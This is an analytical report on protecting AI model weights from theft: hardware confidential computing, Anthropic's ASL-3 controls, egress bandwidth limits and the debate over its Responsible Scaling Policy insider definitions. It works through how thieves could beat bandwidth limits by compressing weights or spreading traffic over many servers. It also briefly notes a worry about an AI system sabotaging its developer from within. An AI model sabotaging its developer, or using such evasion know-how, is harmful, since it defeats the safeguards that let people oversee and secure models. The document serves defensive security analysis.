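| NVIDIA Blackwell | Built in; also encrypts traffic between GPUs | A cloud version was still in preview when NVIDIA announced it in 2026 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Built in; covers a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Large training runs extend over many racks |
| Google TPU | Secure startup; attested platform | No memory encryption on the chip, judging by public documents |
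| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by Amazon's server platform | No equivalent memory encryption on the chip |
| AMD Instinct | Extends protection from the CPU to the GPU | No protected environment on the GPU itself |

NVIDIA called the Google Cloud preview the first cloud offering of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. VentureBeat describes Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first product to extend this protection across a whole rack. This matters for models spread over many GPUs.

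The differences between chips matter to AI companies that use several kinds. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to add AMD chips and custom chips developed with Broadcom to its NVIDIA fleet. It planned to begin deploying its own inference chip, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026. A company could keep its most sensitive weights on the chips with the best protection, but this becomes more expensive as its fleet becomes more varied.

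Even on the H100, the protection has gaps. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a post from a Stanford group that built a private chat system on the chip, explains that the CPU running the inference software also handles the weights, so it must be protected too. The post describes all code and data on the GPU as encrypted, but according to elsiejang1, the chip guards its memory with access controls and doesn't encrypt it during use. Some control data also stays readable, and the timing of memory transfers could leak information. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on AMD's technology for protecting CPUs, which some of these systems depend on.

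The effect on speed is less clear. In 2024 OpenAI said the technology needed more investment to reach the scale and performance that many large models require. Neither its proposal nor Anthropic's description of its own system gives a measured slowdown. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, says customers of the Blackwell preview don't have to compromise on performance.

Encryption probably slows some tasks much more than others. An inference machine decrypts the weights once at startup, and the requests and responses it handles afterwards are tiny compared with the weights. If the model is spread over several processors, they also have to encrypt the intermediate results they exchange while producing each response. In training, processors exchange large amounts of such data at every step, so a given slowdown in communication would delay training more than inference.

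### Whether the three companies use it for their own weights

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) is the most detailed published account of a running system. It describes a service that sends private data from users' phones to Gemini models on TPUs. Only software that has passed attestation can run on these machines, and administrators can't open a command line on them. Google describes the protection of the TPU platform as "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). This is consistent with the table because Google is describing the platform as a whole and doesn't claim that the TPU encrypts its own memory.

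Google built the service to protect user data and makes no claim about the weights. The same barriers should still make it harder for an insider to copy Gemini's weights from these machines, but they don't protect the copies that Google keeps for research or uses to run other products.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the service strongly protects users against malicious insiders, but that Google as an organization could still extract their data if it chose to. This limitation matters for users but less for weights, since Google already owns the weights and is mainly worried about insiders and intruders. The review excluded the AMD-based platform that protects the ordinary processors.

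Google's offer to run Gemini in customers' data centers is the clearest sign that one of the three companies uses confidential computing for its own weights. Hecht's *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* announced that Gemini would soon be available on customers' premises with confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that the arrangement lets model owners guard against unauthorized access or tampering. Google has reason to want this protection because the customer controls the building and the machines. The announcement does not cover Google's own research clusters.

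There is evidence that OpenAI is working on the technology, but not that it uses it for weights. An undated OpenAI job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a team that works on trusted hardware "from boot measurements to GPU confidential computation" and wants someone to help design secure chips. The security statement for OpenAI for Countries links to the May 2024 proposal but doesn't say which parts of it exist. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta have such systems in production, but says only that OpenAI and Anthropic are likely building them.

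The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI protects the checkpoints of its Astra models with encryption and enhanced access controls. Encrypted checkpoints are useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. Their protection against an administrator or a hijacked research account depends on who can obtain the key and whether a processor must pass attestation before receiving it.

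## Anthropic's ASL-3 security controls

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. Until May 2025, all of the company's models ran under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a baseline with security measures meant to stop opportunistic thieves. The next level, ASL-3, consists of a deployment standard against misuse by users and a security standard against theft of the weights. Anthropic activated both standards when it released Claude Opus 4, and describes them in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

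Anthropic made the change because of the risk that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution and said it might switch the measures off if they proved unnecessary. Theft matters because making such weapons takes a long time and many rounds of questions, and a thief with his own copy of the model could keep asking. The security standard therefore focuses on stopping criminals, terrorists, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover the insiders with the most access or states that specifically target Anthropic.

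### Six routes to the weights

Anthropic started by listing six routes an attacker could take to reach the weights. Four are ways of getting in, one is a way of gaining more access once inside, and one is the theft itself. Anthropic links some of its controls to particular routes. The other pairings in this table are inferred from what each control does.

| Route | Anthropic's examples | Controls that bear on it |
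|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Malware, phishing, stolen laptops | Approved programs only; hardware keys; device checks |
| Supply chain | Tampered libraries and development tools; attacks on cloud providers | Code review; package verification; signed builds |
| Physical attacks | Office break-ins, surveillance implants, coercion of staff | Layered office security; guest management |
| Cloud infrastructure | Attacks on internet-facing servers; misconfigured resources | Configuration standards; security review of changes |
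| Privilege escalation | An attacker with limited access who obtains more | Two-party control; narrow roles; session timeouts |
| Exfiltration | Copying data out through the network, a compromised device or an outside service | Bandwidth limits; restricted storage locations; monitoring |

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls to its existing ASL-2 controls. It describes four in some detail: egress bandwidth limits, two-party control, an allowlist of programs for staff devices, and stricter code review. It covers the rest in a few lines because, it says, security professionals already know them. In its announcement, Anthropic presents only the bandwidth limits as unusual and says the other three follow the practice of other security-conscious organizations.

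Network segmentation is among the controls that Anthropic mentions without describing. ASL-2 already called for segmented systems and limits on where staff could store copies of the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, adds that cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. OpenAI's 2024 post left open whether a researcher with access could copy weights into storage with looser rules. Anthropic's policies address that, at least for copies leaving the perimeter. Neither company has published a map of its network zones or said how many hold weights.

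### Two-party control since 2023

Anthropic had recommended two-party control almost two years earlier, in its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*. Under this proposal, nobody at an AI company would have standing access to its critical systems. Employees who needed access would have to give a coworker a business reason and get permission for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already used this method to defend against advanced attackers and insiders, and it thought young AI labs could afford it too. It also suggested that governments make such controls a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

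In 2023 Anthropic was still "implementing" the rule. By May 2025 it described an automated system already in use. Any employee who needs access to the weights signs in with a physical security key, writes a justification, and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Of the four grades of claim, this control falls under "in place".

The physical key protects against phishing because it works only with the genuine login site, so an attacker can't log in with a password collected through a fake page. The key doesn't stop an attacker from using a session that is already open, but two later controls on Anthropic's list make this harder. Privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, which should make a stolen login token useless on the attacker's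 own machine. An attacker who works through the employee's laptop may still pass both checks for a while.

Two-party control also makes attacks easier to detect. If nobody has permanent access, every authorized access follows a recent request with a stated reason, so an access without such a request stands out.

The rule seems to cover less in practice than was recommended. The 2023 post recommended it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, but the 2025 report describes it only for access to weights. By February 2026 the rule also covered "other sensitive resources", though Anthropic withheld part of the description for public safety reasons. Anthropic has not said how long permissions last, how many employees can obtain them or who may approve a request. RAND's SL3 benchmark is stricter for full copies of the weights, since it requires a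 senior executive among the approvers.

### Code review and staff devices

Two-party control applies to people, but programs read the weights far more often. An attacker who gets malicious code into the software that trains or serves a model does not need his own permission to read the weights.

Anthropic's stricter code review deals with this risk. In repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, some changes need additional reviews, and particular teams own the most critical files. Every change must also carry a cryptographic signature, so an attacker can't submit one in a colleague's name without her signing key. The system that turns code into finished programs also checks signatures, following SLSA, an industry framework for recording where software came from. Anthropic had recommended SLSA in its 2023 post, noting that a model released this way has a chain of custody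 back to its developer.

Anthropic uses Claude to speed up the review of routine changes, especially in less sensitive files and when rechecking minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. But a small update after approval is a good place to hide something malicious, because the reviewers think they have finished. Anthropic does not explain how it decides that an update is minor or whether a person always gives the final approval.

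Binary allowlisting lets only approved programs run on staff devices. If an employee opens an attachment that tries to install an unknown program, the device blocks the program even if nobody has identified it as malware. Anthropic claims only that the allowlist, together with its detection software, stops "less sophisticated malware". That limit is sensible because engineers need tools such as Python and a web browser, and any device that allows these tools will also run whatever scripts an attacker can feed to them.

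### How long a theft takes under a bandwidth limit

Even if every other control has failed, a bandwidth limit gives security staff or automated systems time to notice an attacker's unusual traffic and cut it off.

The time he needs to copy the weights is

t = 8S / (c × f × R)

Here t is the time in seconds and S is the file size in bytes, which the factor of 8 converts to bits. R is the permitted rate in bits per second. The compression ratio, c, is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it, and f is the share of the permitted rate he can use without anyone noticing.

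If a thief copies a 1 terabyte (TB) file, or 8 trillion bits, without compressing it and can use the whole connection, c and f are both 1. The copy then takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, or 800,000 seconds (9.3 days) at 10 megabits per second. These figures are illustrations, because Anthropic has not published its bandwidth limits or the exact size of its models. It has described its weights as "multi-terabyte", and a 3 TB file would take three times as long.

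| Compression (c) | Share used (f) | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 100% | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| None (1) | 10% | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 4-fold | 100% | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 4-fold | 10% | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 16-fold | 100% | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| 16-fold | 10% | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |
| 16-fold | 1% | 14 hours | 58 days |

The share f depends on how good the monitoring is. A thief who fills the connection crowds out normal traffic and should set off an alarm. If he keeps to a tenth of the limit, his traffic may look like that of a slightly busy day, but he has to stay hidden ten times as long.

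Compression makes model weights faster to steal. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to four, the kind of shortcut RAND warned about, makes the file four times smaller. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika reported up to 16-fold compression with minimal trade-offs, enough to cut a theft from months to days. They achieved this by designing the compression for theft. A company needs a compressed model to run quickly in everyday use, but a thief can take as long as he likes to unpack the file. Both researchers returned to the subject in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell how well Claude's weights would compress, so a cautious defender has to assume a high value of c.

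How low a bandwidth limit must be depends on how quickly the company can react. Suppose it needs a day to notice the traffic and block it. In that time, a thief using all of a 10-megabit-per-second connection can send 108 gigabytes, about a tenth of an uncompressed 1 TB file. Compressed 16-fold, the file takes up only 62.5 gigabytes, and the thief would have all of it after about 14 hours. For SL4, RAND suggests a far stricter cap of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, which for a 1 TB file averages about 13 kilobits per second. A full copy would then take 20 years, or 15 months with 16-fold compression.

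In May 2025, Anthropic called its bandwidth limits "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had compromised much of the company's other systems, which implies that they were not yet that low. Nine months later, Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary" but claimed only that the limits made large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". It is also unclear which machines the limits covered. In June 2025, Anthropic's paper on its encrypted inference system still described a bandwidth limit on the servers that hold decrypted weights as a possible later addition. The control was therefore partly in place in 2025, and Anthropic has since published no figures that would show how much it has progressed.

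To set any limit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

### The problem of customer traffic

The limit on outbound data has to be high enough for legitimate traffic. A training cluster may need to send out little more than logs and results, but a server that answers customers sends text all day. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg et al., 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, which is also about the size of a frontier model. A limit just high enough for that text, about 93 megabits per second, would let the whole model out in one day.

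The estimate is rough and contains an error. Rinberg and colleagues started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles about a trillion tokens a day. At 2 bytes per token, they calculated 500 GB a day, but the correct figure is 2 TB. With that corrected, their remaining steps give about 4 TB a day for OpenAI, and a thief would need only six hours. However, a large company spreads its traffic over several data centers, and each can have its own limit. A reader of the post separately estimated both the daily text from one data center and the size of a model at 1 to 10 TB. On those figures, the theft could take anywhere from a few hours to ten days.

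Compressing the text sent to customers can lower the limit without turning any of them away. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed this more than a year before Anthropic announced its limits. The server compresses each answer before it crosses the restricted connection, and a machine on the other side restores it and sends it to the customer. If the text shrinks to a tenth of its size, the limit can also fall to a tenth.

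Language models are good at this kind of compression because they predict text. In a method called arithmetic coding, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the token that follows takes fewer bits to encode the higher its assigned probability was. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, while a token with a probability of 1 percent takes almost 7. The receiving machine runs the same model, so it can reconstruct the text exactly.

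Common compression software such as gzip reduces text to about 33 percent of its size, and language models have reduced Wikipedia articles to about 10 percent. Rinberg and colleagues tested compression with language models on real conversations between people and chatbots. Mistral-7B, a small open model, reduced the text to 18 percent of its size, or 9 percent with adapters, which are small add-ons trained on subjects such as medicine or math. They estimate that a theft that now takes one day would take five days with the plain model and ten with the adapters.

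Methods that save more change the text. When a model rewrote its own answers as briefly as possible, answers to math and coding problems shrank to about 3 percent of their original size, at which the researchers estimate a theft would take about 20 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) presents their most extreme method, which sends almost no text. A weak model outside the restricted connection drafts an answer, then improves it by asking ten yes-or-no questions of a strong model inside. A copy of the weak model on the inside can generate the same questions from the customer's prompt, so only the ten one-bit answers need to leave. If this always worked, a theft would take about 250 days. But it closed only 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, and Rinberg and colleagues say it is not ready for use. Anthropic helped fund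 or supply computing for this research but has not said that it compresses customers' text in any of these ways.

Greenblatt's proposal relies on text being easier to compress than weights, which is less certain if the thief doesn't mind losing a little accuracy. In the one-day example, compressing the text tenfold extends the theft to ten days, but a thief who compresses the weights 16-fold would need only 15 hours. The defender is still better off, because without text compression the same thief would need an hour and a half.

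These times also assume that the thief takes over the entire connection, which would cut off every customer. A reader of the post by Rinberg and colleagues asked whether someone would notice if all requests to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Surely someone would, much sooner. If the thief can take only a tenth of the connection without being noticed, the 15 hours become about six days. But the company must keep spare capacity for busy periods, and the thief can use it when few customers are online. A daily cap on total data, in addition to the cap on speed, would reduce this problem.

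A company can also inspect the content of outgoing data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests using a language model to check how predictable outgoing text is. Ordinary answers are fairly predictable, while encoded weights look like noise. The company could then allow, for example, only 1 GB a day to bypass the filter. At that rate, copying 2 TB would take 2,000 days, or 125 days with 16-fold compression. Images and audio are harder to check this way.

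In 2024, before any company had announced such limits, Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that they could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals the weights without breaching the data center's physical security. He gave a serious effort about a 60 percent chance of at least providing a useful line of defense. Anthropic's wording fits this more modest goal.

### What a bandwidth limit can't stop

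Someone could steal the weights without using the network by carrying them out of the building on a drive. Anthropic's examples of physical attacks concern its offices, but the weights are mostly in data centers that cloud providers run, so protection against this kind of theft depends heavily on those providers.

Bandwidth limits also work only where they are installed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their own cloud services, and each service needs access to a copy of the weights. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent security and lists examples, including access approval, code review, audit logs and penetration tests. The list doesn't mention bandwidth limits, though it may not be complete. The number of places to protect is also growing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's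 report, the company warned that new computing capacity was coming online at providers whose security varied in maturity.

Limits on how much data each machine can send don't necessarily keep the total for the whole site low. If an attacker controls 10,000 servers that each hold or can read the weights, each server needs to send only 100 megabytes to get a 1 TB file out. The site's total outbound data also needs a cap, preferably enforced by equipment that the attacker can't reconfigure from a compromised server.

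Small secrets can be sent out under almost any practical bandwidth limit. An adapter that customizes a model for one customer may be only 100 megabytes, which would take 80 seconds to send over a 10-megabit-per-second connection. Under a limit of 1 gigabyte per day, it would take 2.4 hours. Source code, passwords and notes on training methods can be smaller still. To protect such files, a company has to rely on access rules, allowlists and traffic inspection.

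An attacker who can use a model may not need its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work, and the models available to them included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic cut off the access the day it learned of it and found that nobody had taken weights. A bandwidth limit would not have stopped the contractors, because each answer was a small, apparently legitimate piece of text.

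Training another model on Claude's answers (distillation) is also hard to stop this way. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic considers an attack successful if roughly 10,000 transcripts are enough to measurably improve the other model. If each transcript were 100 kilobytes, they would total 1 gigabyte, a thousandth of the 1 TB file. Anthropic tries to make such transcripts less useful by summarizing Claude's reasoning before customers see it.

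### Audits, staffing and exceptions

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expects about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security. In May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent, a figure that includes "security-adjacent" roles. It did not say which jobs count as adjacent, and a slightly stricter definition might have put the figure below 5 percent. The percentage also measures effort, not how well the security works.

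Anthropic listed four certifications and attestations that required outside audits. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI. CSA STAR Level 2 is an outside assessment of cloud security. All four are useful evidence that Anthropic follows established procedures, but they apply to many kinds of companies, and none requires an auditor to try to steal a model's weights.

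Other outside experts had audited the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called important suggestions for improving it. Anthropic did not name the experts or publish their findings. A design audit does not show whether the controls work every day. To check that, the standard calls for auditors to examine a sample of the controls in operation. Anthropic said it would keep bringing in outside reviewers to assess how effective its measures were. It also uses penetration testers and pays people who report flaws, but it gave no results for the weight protections.

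Anthropic's May 2025 report acknowledges exceptions to its security controls, listing "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Some exceptions are hard to avoid. Under a limit of 10 megabits per second, Anthropic would need more than nine days to send a 1 TB model to a new data center, so it must have a faster approved path for its own copies. An attacker who finds that path can get around the limit. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions existed, which controls they affected or how long they lasted.

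Later documents have not filled this gap. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the same ten notable controls that the company had listed in February. Anthropic had attached caveats to six of them, but it redacted the caveats and did not indicate which six had them. Readers therefore can't tell whether a given control, such as egress bandwidth limits, has a serious qualification.

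Anthropic also said that it may eventually have to keep weights and other key assets on air-gapped networks, and it described the bandwidth limits as preparation for this. Each time the company lowers a limit, it has to find out which data needs to leave, and an air-gapped network would have to work without any data leaving.

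## Whether Anthropic met its own standard, and how the standard changed

Anthropic decides for itself whether its controls are strong enough for ASL-3. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, staff wrote a report on the safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The policy's wording determined what they had to show, and Anthropic changed that wording in the same month it activated ASL-3.

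### Which attackers ASL-3 had to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, requires a model that needs the ASL-3 Security Standard to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic specified which attackers it meant.

| Attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown flaws |
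| States | Programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Insiders | "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders and those a state has compromised |

Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected testing to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

The words "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading because they describe an insider's access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, so an accountant who is an expert hacker counts as basic. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to those systems or can request it for a limited time.

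The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2.1, had taken effect six weeks earlier, on March 31. It listed the same outside attackers but made a much smaller exception for insiders. Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A researcher who stole the weights for money, without government backing, was in scope under version 2.1 but not under version 2.2.

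Anthropic made this change in May, at most 17 days before it activated ASL-3 later that month. Version 2.2 still put every model at ASL-2, so no model had yet needed the stricter standard, and the change didn't excuse a breach that had already happened. But Anthropic relaxed a requirement just before it would have applied, which suggests that the company might not have met the old wording. Its public documents don't show whether it would have.

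If Anthropic had fallen short under either version, it would have needed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights "in a single-purpose, isolated network". If no such measure was good enough, it would have had to delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training any model at least as capable until it met the standard.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Its main fear at this level was that many people would use a model without safeguards to make weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it was more worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within than about stolen weights.

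One employee could put the weights online, which would give a great many people a model without safeguards. The company couldn't recall the weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. The argument about jailbreaks is plausible, but it doesn't account for this risk.

The exception also saves Anthropic less work than it seems to. Criminals stay in scope however they get in, and they often take over the account of someone who already has access. A commenter in a later online discussion doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime if the exception covered a large share of its technical staff. Two-party control helps against hijacked accounts, and it restricts the account's owner in the same way, so a company that can stop a criminal using a researcher's account has already done most of the work needed to stop the researcher.

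### The argument that Anthropic fell short

While version 2.2 was in force, Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued on the forum LessWrong that the company was violating its policy. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument privately one to two months earlier. It starts from the idea that weights are at most as secure as the companies whose computers hold them, and it has five premises:

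1. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, and this includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Neither exception applies to them. Their staff are not Anthropic's "insiders". Nor are they among the roughly ten exceptionally strong groups, because they would not need new attacks on unknown flaws, and a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to about ten.
3. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centers belonging to these three companies. Habryka inferred this from the many cloud regions in which they offer Claude.
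4. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team nearly unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access logs, for example, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a different machine. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras in the buildings or logs that nobody could falsify.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty. His evidence was the 2025 paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, since most of the protections it recommends were not standard in data centers.

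If all five hold, Anthropic was not highly protected against a group it had listed. Habryka didn't consider its choice very reckless. He had long thought its security commitments were unrealistically ambitious, but he objected that it had promised something it was not doing.

In a postscript he made a broader claim with less confidence. He guessed that many attackers without a state's capabilities could now reach the weights, because Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude, and he understood Microsoft's data centers to be substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's. This would be a more serious problem because such attackers would not need an executive's help. The only evidence he offered was Microsoft's general reputation.

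### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections without exception to every environment in which it deployed its models, including its partners' clouds. His account agrees with version 2.2, which required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment met the same criteria. Clinton added that the company would eventually treat some environments differently for ASL-4 and above, and said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

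Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the three companies could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 14 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Clinton had first replied that the protections covered the partners' clouds, but his defense was now that ASL-3 did not have to stop this kind of attack.

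Another Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls only Holden, also argued that the attack was out of scope. He cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported a broad reading of "insider". He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft unless AI became far more capable. His concern at this level was individuals and small groups of terrorists.

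The two then disagreed about how many people the exception covered. Habryka estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it applied to everyone with access to the machines, including data center staff. He and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Holden answered that most of those covered would be inside Anthropic and that he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to weights.

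The definition in Anthropic's policy referred to "access to systems that process model weights", but Holden had understood it to mean authorized access to the weights themselves. He said that even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy was worded that way.

If access to the machines is enough to put someone under the exception, it covers many of the people in Habryka's scenario, and his argument fails. But then ASL-3 offers no assurance against a large group of strangers who work for Anthropic's competitors. If only authorized access to the weights counts, Anthropic has to be highly protected against a technician who can open the server. Holden ended up close to the second reading. He had the impression that Anthropic did have this protection, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

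Version 2.2 supports Habryka's reading of "insider". Anthropic put its definitions in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and in the changelog it justified the exception by saying that few "employees" could steal a model. Neither passage describes a technician at Amazon. Another commenter searched RAND's 2024 report and found that its discussions of insider threats almost always mentioned only employees.

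### What outsiders cannot check

Even if Habryka is right about the wording, his conclusion depends on what people at the cloud providers could do. An unidentified commenter challenged him on this, arguing that physical access to a server is very different from being able to read the data on it. The commenter cited Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's cloud servers, which Amazon designed with hardware restrictions so that even its most privileged staff have no way to access customers' data. The commenter also quoted a review in which the security firm NCC Group found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims".

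Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He thought a mildly sophisticated team could get unencrypted weights out of a typical rack while it was running Claude.

The commenter has the better evidence about a lone technician at Amazon, because an outside firm examined the system. That examination is weaker evidence against Habryka's scenario, in which an executive orders the theft and the company that designed the safeguards helps defeat them. NCC Group also distinguished between insiders and the company itself in its review of Google's private AI service. Claude also runs on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where Amazon's design doesn't apply. In June 2025, Anthropic said it relied on its providers to physically secure the hardware.

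Outsiders can check the first premise by reading the policy, and they can argue about the second. The third is very likely true, although outsiders can't tell from the sales regions which buildings hold weights or whether Anthropic requires special arrangements there. The fourth and fifth depend on facts that Anthropic and its partners keep private: who can enter the rooms, whether Anthropic can verify the logs, how the machines are configured, and whether the weights are encrypted in memory. Without those facts, the "probably" in the title of Habryka's post is a guess about the strength of other companies' security.

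Some readers rejected the scenario as absurd. On Twitter, Max Hodak argued that such a theft would be a felony, would permanently damage Microsoft, and had almost no chance of happening. Habryka also thought it unlikely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker, regardless of how likely those attackers were to try.

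Habryka suggested that Anthropic fix the policy by making an explicit exception for major computing providers, using a word other than "insider", or at least defining that word clearly. Holden said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point. He also said he now thought that putting so much specific detail in the policy was probably a mistake.

### Version 3.0 drops the list of attackers

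Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic adopted none of Habryka's three proposals in the main text. It removed the list of attackers and the definitions of insiders.

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What must ASL-3 security achieve? | High protection against listed attackers | Protections at least as strong as the existing ones |
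| Which insiders are excluded? | Those with access to systems that process weights | No definition |
| What happens if security falls short? | Equivalent temporary measures, or deletion of the weights and a pause in training | No fixed consequence at this level; Anthropic reports noteworthy changes |
| Is protection against state attackers required? | Yes, at the highest threshold for automating AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |

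For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls. It may change the details as long as the protections remain at least as robust.

The commitment in version 3.0 is real, but it is much harder for outsiders to test than the one in version 2.2. A critic could challenge version 2.2 by naming an attacker on the list and arguing that the attacker would succeed. Now a critic has to show that the controls have weakened, which requires knowing how strong they were before. Anthropic has published neither its bandwidth limits nor the number of people who can obtain the weights, so outsiders could not tell if it moderately loosened either.

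Anthropic also changed what it promises for more dangerous models. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry but says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. For models that help develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

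Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem: if one careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. Part of this reasoning was already in version 2.2, where a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, notes that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't implement the required mitigations in time. Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay highly capable models, but only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

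Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. This objection is especially strong for protecting weights, because much of the evidence for such an argument has to stay secret.

The recommendations take insiders more seriously than version 2.2 did. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should show that even employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic is less strict about rival companies, which "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights" if a credible safety regime binds them. Under such a regime, Google could host Claude without counting as a possible thief, which is close to the exception Habryka suggested.

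Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8. None of the revisions changed the promise about ASL-3 protections. In April, Anthropic added that it might consider a pause in situations other than those listed in version 3.0. Several revisions redefined the capabilities at which Anthropic recommends SL4, so they affect when stronger security is due more than what it should be.

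### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Much of the detail that Anthropic took out of the policy now appears in two kinds of document. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the company's goals in several areas and defines security as preventing the "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. This is broader than weight isolation, since an intruder could secretly alter a model without copying anything out. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets and says they are "not hard commitments", so they count as planned in this report.

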